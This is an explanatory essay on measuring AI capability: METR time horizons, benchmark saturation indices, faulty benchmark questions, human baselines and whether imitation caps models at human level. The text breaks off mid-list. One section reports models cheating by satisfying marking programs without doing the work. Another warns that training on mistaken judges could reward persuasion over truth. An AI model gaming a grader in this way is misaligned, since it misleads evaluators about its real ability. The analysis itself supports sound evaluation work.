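To place a model on any scale, a tester needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR ran short of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do. METR's estimate for the model was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

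Only five of the 228 tasks in that suite take people more than 16 hours. A model usually gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so the evidence at that length amounts to about five results. If a model completes three of the five, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anything from 15% to 95%. METR marks every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, even though it had enlarged the suite only that January. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger set, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, so the method seems reliable enough where tasks are plentiful. A suite that has run out of hard tasks is close to saturation, and we can learn little about the models from a flat score on it.

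In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its new tasks include much longer ones. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The human times for these long tasks are largely estimates, so the warning about errors that grow with length applies more strongly to them than to the old suite.

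METR also added work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures show that a model with a time horizon of a week on automatically marked tasks can still fail at work that a person might finish sooner, though they don't prove a limit.

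Another way to avoid running out of tasks is to use one that nobody can finish. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, but calls this cost very uncertain. Six AI models started from an already fast version and had up to $10,000 each. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and below that budget the AI achieved more than a person would for the same money. The contest has no maximum score, but gains get harder to find as the record improves, so the scale does not stay fixed for the models being compared.

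### Which runs count as successes

In June 2026 METR gave three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differed in how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated by satisfying the marking program without doing the work.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of some length, with 8 honest successes, 6 failures and 6 cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 57% if the tester leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. Going from 40% to 70% raises the log odds by 1.25. If the curve has a slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length, the same shift at every length would make the horizon about three doublings longer, or more than eight times as long. When the curve is this shallow, a modest change in how cheats are marked can change the horizon greatly. The two larger figures for Sol also depend on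 the shape of the curve, because they are far beyond the longest task in the suite.

Counting runs where the model cheated as successes is wrong for a claim about what the model can do, though it might suit a study of how easily models fool a marking program. Counting them as failures is the safest way to get a lower bound, but it may hide some ability, because the model might have managed the task without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do. If it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, leaving those runs out overstates its ability. The cleanest fix is to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

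A similar question arises even when models don't cheat. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. A project's maintainers might send back code that passes every test. A model's horizon is then longer for passing tests than for producing usable work, and anyone who reports a horizon should specify which one they mean.

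## Reading a benchmark whose scores have stopped rising

When the best scores on a benchmark stop rising, AI has not necessarily reached a limit, though people often conclude that it has. A test that has run out of hard tasks, as METR's nearly did, can't measure further progress. Scores can also flatten because the marking is wrong, or because the test has too few questions to distinguish between two good models.

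| Explanation | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The systems have mastered the task | Top scores cluster near 100% | Test them on new questions of the same kind |
| The test is faulty | Strong models all fail the same questions | Ask experts to re-mark those questions |
| The test is too small | Gaps between top models are smaller than the sampling error | Calculate the sampling error |
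| The systems are stuck | Top scores cluster well below what a perfect system would get | Change the tools, the budget or the model |

Several of these can be true of the same benchmark.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level that seems achievable. If the best models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant.

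MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, is saturated because the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, a general test updated regularly to make it harder for models to have memorised the answers, is stagnant. Its five best models were also about one point apart, but they scored around 79%.

Saturation gives a lower bound on ability, provided the scores aren't inflated. Akhtar and colleagues list MATH-500 as contaminated, meaning some of its questions have appeared in training data, so new problems of the same kind would test mastery better. Stagnation is an observed plateau, and a new kind of model may end it.

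### Working out the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also propose an index from 0 to 1 that measures how tightly the top scores cluster. It uses the best score (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of questions (n).

1. Take the effective number of questions, n_eff = n^0.5. This is the default weighting.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff].
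3. Divide the gap by it: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. The index is exp(−R²).

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%. The effective number of questions is 20, so SE is √[(0.0475 + 0.0651) / 20] = 0.075. R is 0.02 / 0.075 = 0.27, which gives an index of 0.93. The table compares this result with one for a test on which the models do much worse, and with the results of using all 400 questions in step 1 instead of 20.

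| Best and fifth-best scores | Index, default weighting | Index, full sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 93% | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 32% and 30% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Akhtar and colleagues describe an index of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high. The models in the second row fail two-thirds of the questions, yet their index is higher than the first row's, so a high index alone doesn't show mastery. The formula contains no maximum score. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. A reader has to look at the scores themselves to tell saturation from stagnation.

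The weighting also strongly affects which of the five bands a benchmark falls in. Akhtar and colleagues chose the default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors. When they used the full sample size instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging a single one.

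Even an index of 0.24 doesn't mean that the difference between two models is reliable. By the usual 95% standard, R has to exceed 1.96, which corresponds to an index below about 0.02. Using the full sample size, it takes about 1,080 questions to distinguish a score of 95% from 93%, and about 4,100 to distinguish 32% from 30%. Testers can often use fewer questions if they compare the two models question by question, because both models answered the same questions.

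### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The index cannot separate the two states, so some of the 29 are stagnant, as LiveBench is.

A high index was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. The age trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. A plausible reason for the age trend is that developers keep optimising their models against the same questions, though the study can't establish the cause.

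Larger tests had lower index values, partly because of how the formula works. With top scores of 95% and 93%, increasing the number of questions from 400 to 10,000 lowers the default index from 0.93 to 0.70, even though no model has changed. A larger test can reveal smaller differences between models, but its lower index value doesn't show that models take longer to master it.

Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. There was more evidence on answer format, with 28 fixed-choice benchmarks and 31 open-answer ones, and the study found no meaningful difference between them. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

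### Faulty questions lower the maximum score

If some correct answers are marked wrong, even a perfect system can't get a full score. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how many questions are faulty before treating a plateau as a limit on models.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model changes the code, and tests check whether the change works. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. One set of tests, for example, required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions.

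The audit puts a rough maximum on honest scores:

1. 59.4% of 138 is 82 faulty problems.
2. 82 out of 500 is 16.4%.
3. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6%.

The best model was less than three points below that. But models can pass a faulty test if they remember the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its chain of thought mentioned release notes that included a detail missing from the problem description. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some original problems or solutions.

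Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the total improvement in six months. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems. Only about 13 of those failures are genuine if the model passed none of the 82 faulty problems, but about 44 are genuine if it passed 31 of them. The score alone doesn't show which count is closer to the truth, so it is poor evidence about the limits of AI programming.

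The audit also looked only at problems that o3 found difficult. Tests that accept bad solutions would mostly be among the other 362.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working under human supervision classed 200 of these as broken, and human engineers classed 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

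If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, yet the best model passed 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. At most 531 of those were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers', so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Others have hidden requirements that a model might guess or remember. Broken tasks can therefore inflate a score as well as hold it down, so a rising score needs auditing too.

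OpenAI sells coding models, so it is not a neutral judge of these tests, but outsiders can check the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, its benchmark of original mathematics problems. The problems come in four tiers, and the hardest, Tier 4, is research-level. At the benchmark's release, an estimated 7% of problems had errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the project page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

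Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on the corrected set but rank in much the same order. The faulty version was therefore a fair guide to which model was better, but a poor measure of how close any of them was to the maximum, which an estimate of a ceiling depends on.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, contains only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Selecting questions this way gives scores on a new benchmark plenty of room to rise, but makes the first scores hard to interpret.

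Suppose a model has an even chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 candidate questions. A benchmark's makers run it once, discard the 500 or so questions it gets right and keep the rest, so its score on the finished benchmark is 0%. If they run the same model again, it gets about 50%, though it has not improved. Real filtering has a weaker effect, because models tend to get the same result each time they are asked the same question. Still, the lowest early scores understate what the models could do, and part of the first rise in scores may not reflect progress.

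Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 candidates have a wrong answer in the answer key, and models solve 80% of the other 950. They fail 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% in the finished benchmark. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to 34%. A benchmark that selects for difficulty therefore needs more careful checking than one that doesn't, and the need grows as the models used for filtering improve.

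Such a benchmark can still rank models. Akhtar and colleagues found that the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam spanned 11.4 points, and gave the benchmark a low index of 0.22. That figure uses the default weighting, which counts the exam's 2,500 questions as 50. With the full sample size, R is 8.7 and the index is practically zero, so the differences between those models are far too large to be sampling error.

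### How some low scores ended

Low, tightly packed scores do not necessarily mark a barrier. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, none of the six leading models it tested solved more than 2% of the problems. On Tier 4, which followed in July 2025, the best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of that name. The corrected set has 41 private problems, so Astra solved 40 of them, or 97.6%.

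| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% |

The first three results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the next two.

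The correction explains some of the jump between the third row and the fourth. Epoch AI fixed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. It normally scores models on all but two public problems, which left 48 in the original set, at least 29 of them sound. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48, for an official score of 38%. If all 18 were sound, it solved at most 62% of the sound problems. The same adjustment raises the launch score only from 5% to about 8%, so most of the climb to 97.6% came from better models.

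Advance access to the problems doesn't seem to explain it either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had trained on the 28, they should have done better on those than on the 20. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 and 50% of the 20, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively.

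Tier 4 is also small, with 41 private problems in the corrected set, each worth 2.4 points. Claude Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to five problems, and R is about 1.4, below the 1.96 needed for a reliable difference. Noise could explain the order of two neighbouring models, though the climb from 5% to 97.6% is far too large for that.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and, on the same day, 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The adapter preserves the model's hidden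 reasoning from one call to the next.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different systems. The standard harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other score shows that this model can reach 99.9% with a suitable harness, so the 37 points it misses on the standard harness don't mark a limit of the model itself. Anyone quoting either score as a limit should name the harness.

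Smaller differences in set-up have affected FrontierMath scores as well. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% with a limit ten times higher. An earlier model, o3-mini, scored 32% in OpenAI's tests but 11% in Epoch AI's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations: better supporting software at OpenAI, more computing power per answer, or a different selection of problems.

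These histories show that low scores on a new benchmark may not be a limit. But they are not a fair sample of plateaus, because benchmarks attract attention when scores rise sharply. To estimate how often plateaus end, someone would have to list flat benchmarks in advance and follow all of them, including those that developers stopped working on.

### Estimating how much models could ever solve

A single run may miss problems that a model can sometimes solve. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes 11 runs under identical conditions, one of which produced the correct answer. At that success rate, there is a 39% chance that ten runs would all fail.

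In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 the models of that time could solve. It ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and counted the problems that the model solved at least once. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are not a serious problem.

| Number of runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs, in points |
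|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that continues, the next adds 0.5 points and later ones add nothing, so the cap is about 47%. If each gain is instead a fixed fraction of the previous one, about 0.73 on average, the remaining gains total four points and the cap is about 50%. Epoch AI acknowledges that the curve could also keep rising very slowly without any cap.

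Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. This rules out there being many problems that GPT-5 would solve with moderately more attempts, but not problems with a very low success rate. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. It would have an 88% chance of failing all 132 attempts.

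Epoch AI next combined these runs with 95 others, from various models:

1. At least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.
2. More runs of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, might add 7 points.
3. More runs of all the other models might add 6 points, which gives a cap of 70%.
4. Up to 10% of the problems might be faulty, so about 20% were sound but beyond the models' reach.

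The third step is a guess, as Epoch AI says. The estimate also depends on which tools the systems could use. Only ChatGPT Agent could search the web, and 14 of the 165 problems were solved by no other system.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't refute the 70% estimate, which applied only to the models of October 2025 and was not a ceiling for AI in general. Epoch AI expected newer models to do better and projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

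The assumption about faulty problems was a more serious weakness. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 43%, more than four times the 10% it had allowed for. The share that no model had solved by October 2025 was also 43%. These may not be the same problems, since a model can sometimes match a faulty answer key. But if the two groups overlapped heavily, the models of 2025 could already solve most of the sound problems, and the 70% cap was due more to errors in the answer key than to the models' limits. Running those models on the corrected set would show how large the overlap was.

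## Comparing machines with people

People's results on a benchmark show how much of it is solvable. If two people independently reach the expected answer to a question, the answer key is probably right. The first version of FrontierMath needed this check. The upper limit for machines in general is at least as high as the human score, because the brain is a physical system that performs at that level, but any particular kind of model may have a lower limit. Many people also treat human level as an upper bound, which needs a separate argument.

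### Choices behind a human score

A human baseline is the result of people doing the same tasks as the machine. Anyone who sets one has to make five choices:

1. Which people take part: a random sample, experts, the best in the world, or a team whose answers count together.
2. How long they have.
3. Which tools they may use, including AI.
4. What they earn for doing well.
5. How many attempts they get, and whether the score counts the average attempt or the best one.

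For a general comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the machine against a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions, answer format and tools. The result is the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms. The machine doesn't have to beat the sample's highest score, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

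The highest human score also depends on how many people take part. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten people scores about 75 on average, the best of 100 about 85, and the best of 1,000 about 92. "Better than the best human" therefore means little without the number of people tested.

A team can do much better than its members. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

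Time and tools matter most on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe the human baselines for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people had eight hours to do as well as they could. The participants also had access to AI tools, so their scores may be too high for a comparison with machines.

Money seems to matter less on short tasks. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with and without a chatbot, paying for correct answers raised accuracy by only about three percentage points.

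### Faults in published comparisons

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines of several language benchmarks. One was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the leading systems beat the human baseline six times. They found these faults:

- People and systems answered different questions. On most of the tasks, people saw a random 100 questions, while systems took the whole test.
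- The scores were not comparable. Some tasks used the majority answer of several workers, while another averaged the workers' individual scores.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody had reported it.
- Some answers in the key were wrong or debatable. A system can learn the key's habits from training examples, but a person can't.
- Descriptions often left out who the people were and what instructions they had received.

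Small samples alone undermine some claims of superhuman performance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the human baseline was 89.0% and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or 3.1 points, so the 95% range runs from about 83% to 95%. The best system's score is well within that range.

Most of these faults lower the human score and make machines look superhuman too early, but majority voting has the opposite effect. Readers can't correct for either without details about the human participants, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and the resources they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025)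 compared three AI developers' reports with the whole standard and found that the reports gave many of the required details inconsistently and omitted a few.

### How 66% and 100% can describe the same people

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule that turns one grid into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to new grids. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. On the final set, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, yet each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

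Simple probability shows how both can be true. Suppose seven people try each puzzle, roughly the number of attempts per grid in the study, and each person has a 66% chance of solving it:

1. The chance that all seven fail is 0.34^7, or 0.05%.
2. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 7 × 0.66 × 0.34^6, or 0.71%.
3. So at least two people solve 99.2% of the puzzles.

Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which makes 100% harder to reach. Suppose each person has a 96% chance of solving any puzzle in one half of the set and a 36% chance in the other half, for the same 66% average. If seven people tried each puzzle, about 22% of the hard puzzles would have fewer than two solvers, which is 11% of the whole set. But Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it, so the way they selected puzzles guarantees much of the 100%.

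The 66% is the success rate for a typical attempt, while the 100% is a panel's score on a set that excludes the puzzles the panel failed to solve. A model that scores 80% does better than a typical tester and worse than the panel. A fair comparison with the panel would require running the model several times and counting a puzzle as solved if enough runs succeeded.

The 100% is the better figure for estimating a ceiling, because it shows that every puzzle has a solution people can find. The earlier ARC-AGI-1 gives similar evidence with less selection. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles and together solved all of them. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten randomly chosen online workers tried each public puzzle, with three attempts each, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

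Human times are less certain than these solve rates. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about five minutes. On METR's scale, which measures tasks by human working time, the difference is almost one doubling.

### The argument that imitation stops at human level

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. This suggests an upper bound:

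1. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in its data.
2. So a perfectly trained model gives each answer as often as people do.
3. Its expected score is then the average of those people's scores.
4. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the model can't outperform the best person it learned from.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for a model that gives each answer with the probability it has learned for it. The proof assumes that each person is equally likely to have supplied any given answer.

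But a model doesn't have to pick each chess move with the probability it has learned. It does that when a setting called temperature is 1. At a lower temperature T, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which favours the most probable move. The table shows how often a model picks the best move in two positions. In the first, people choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. In the second, they choose the best move 30% of the time, one blunder 50% of the time, and each of two other moves 10% of the time.

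| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 11% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the model in effect picks the most common choice among the players. This removes mistakes that differ from player to player but reinforces any that most of them make.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on records of online chess games, without giving them the rules. Each model's training data included only games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than the other two.

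The researchers attribute that failure to a lack of variety. Stronger players chose more similar moves, so a vote could correct less. Their results don't show how far imitation can surpass the best people, because 1500 is an ordinary amateur rating. They also caution that removing mistakes isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

A model that imitates people can also outperform each of them, because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer has the opposite scores. Each averages 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates the text exactly will answer 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of questions correctly in each subject, even at temperature 1. The third step of the argument therefore fails.

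*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection, and calls the removal of scattered mistakes skill denoising. The researchers tested both on a language model that learned invented facts from simulated experts. In one denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew as few as 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A third route, skill generalization, combines facts that no single expert knew together, and works only if the facts share a structure that the model can learn.

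### Learning without human examples

Reinforcement learning trains a system to succeed instead of to match people, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply to it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. It started with random moves and had no human games to copy. In each position it searched ahead for a good move, then trained its network to predict both the result of that search and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger.

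After training for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee was the earlier version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. Accuracy at predicting expert moves was therefore a poor guide to playing strength.

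Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say that the method is more powerful because human knowledge no longer limits it. But AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm with human games and hand-designed features, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. Starting from human data didn't hold Master to human level, though it may have made it weaker, since a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against it.

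Both programs automatically received a perfect signal of success, because the rules of Go determine who won even when both players are far better than any person.

### Evidence from persuasion

Persuasion has no fixed rules, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with five groups of people. It is a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and also funded the research.

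The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

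| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

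Hackenburg and colleagues used a human baseline that avoids most of the faults in SuperGLUE's. They tested several kinds of people on the same task, gave the strongest ones time to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. If they had tested only random online workers, they would have found an AI lead twice as large as the one over coached debaters.

No debater was clearly better than the AI, but each had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

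The AI's lead came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI tied with the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Whether AI exceeds human level here therefore depends on whether both sides are held to the same time and word limits.

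In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect on giving was detectable about four and a half months later. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect.

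*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models were also more persuasive than paid participants and political consultants. The upper limit for persuading strangers in a text chat is thus probably above what skilled people can do. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced salespeople or politicians, and their results don't cover speech, face-to-face meetings or people who already trust each other.

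### Tasks without a signal above human level

The routes past human level become much harder when nobody can tell whether an answer is better than the best human one, as in Narayanan's example of legal arguments. If people have to judge the answers, their judgments carry less information as the answers improve. A judge who picks the better of two answers 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits per comparison. At 55% accuracy, each comparison supplies 0.007 bits, so training would need about 70 times as many to get the same information, and at 50% the comparisons supply none.

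Judges who make systematic mistakes are a worse problem, because a system trained on their judgments learns to exploit those mistakes. In the persuasion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell which partners were making things up. A model trained on such reactions could become far more convincing than any person without becoming more truthful. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of the transcripts partly because people could use them and the measured changes in attitude to train persuasion models.

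This is a reason to expect slower progress above human level, but it doesn't prove a ceiling there. A system might still improve by combining knowledge from many people, or by learning skills in fields with good signals and applying them elsewhere. How well skills transfer is one of the main uncertainties in any estimate for law, management or philosophy.

Machines also still fail at work that people do routinely, as Epoch AI's tests on its own work showed. ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI, and the best model tested scored 3% in May 2025. But such gaps can close quickly, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. While a gap lasts, it shows what current models lack, but it doesn't lower the upper limit for machines in general, since people have already shown that the task is possible.

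Human performance is a reference point, and its distance from the ceiling has to be worked out for each task. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult already plays perfectly, so no machine can do better. Neither people nor machines can predict a chaotic process better than chance beyond its forecast limit. In Go, the ceiling is far above the best professionals, and nobody knows how far. For legal argument, people can't yet measure above-human performance well enough to say where the ceiling is.

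## Testing whether a failure marks a limit

When people can do a task and a model can't, the failure may come from the test, from the way the tester used the model, or from a real limit. Six questions help to tell these apart:

1. Is the task solvable?
2. Does a complete answer fit within the number of tokens the model may write?
3. Is the scoring fair, in that it accepts every correct answer and penalises only the failure in question?
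4. Do tools or more attempts change the result?
5. Does it help to split the task into smaller pieces?
6. Does further training help?

If the task is unsolvable, the answer is too long or the scoring is unfair, we learn little about the model from the result. If the model does better with tools, extra attempts, training or a task split into smaller pieces, the failure was real but applies only to the system as tested. A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how to use the questions.

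### The reported collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty square, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
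- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

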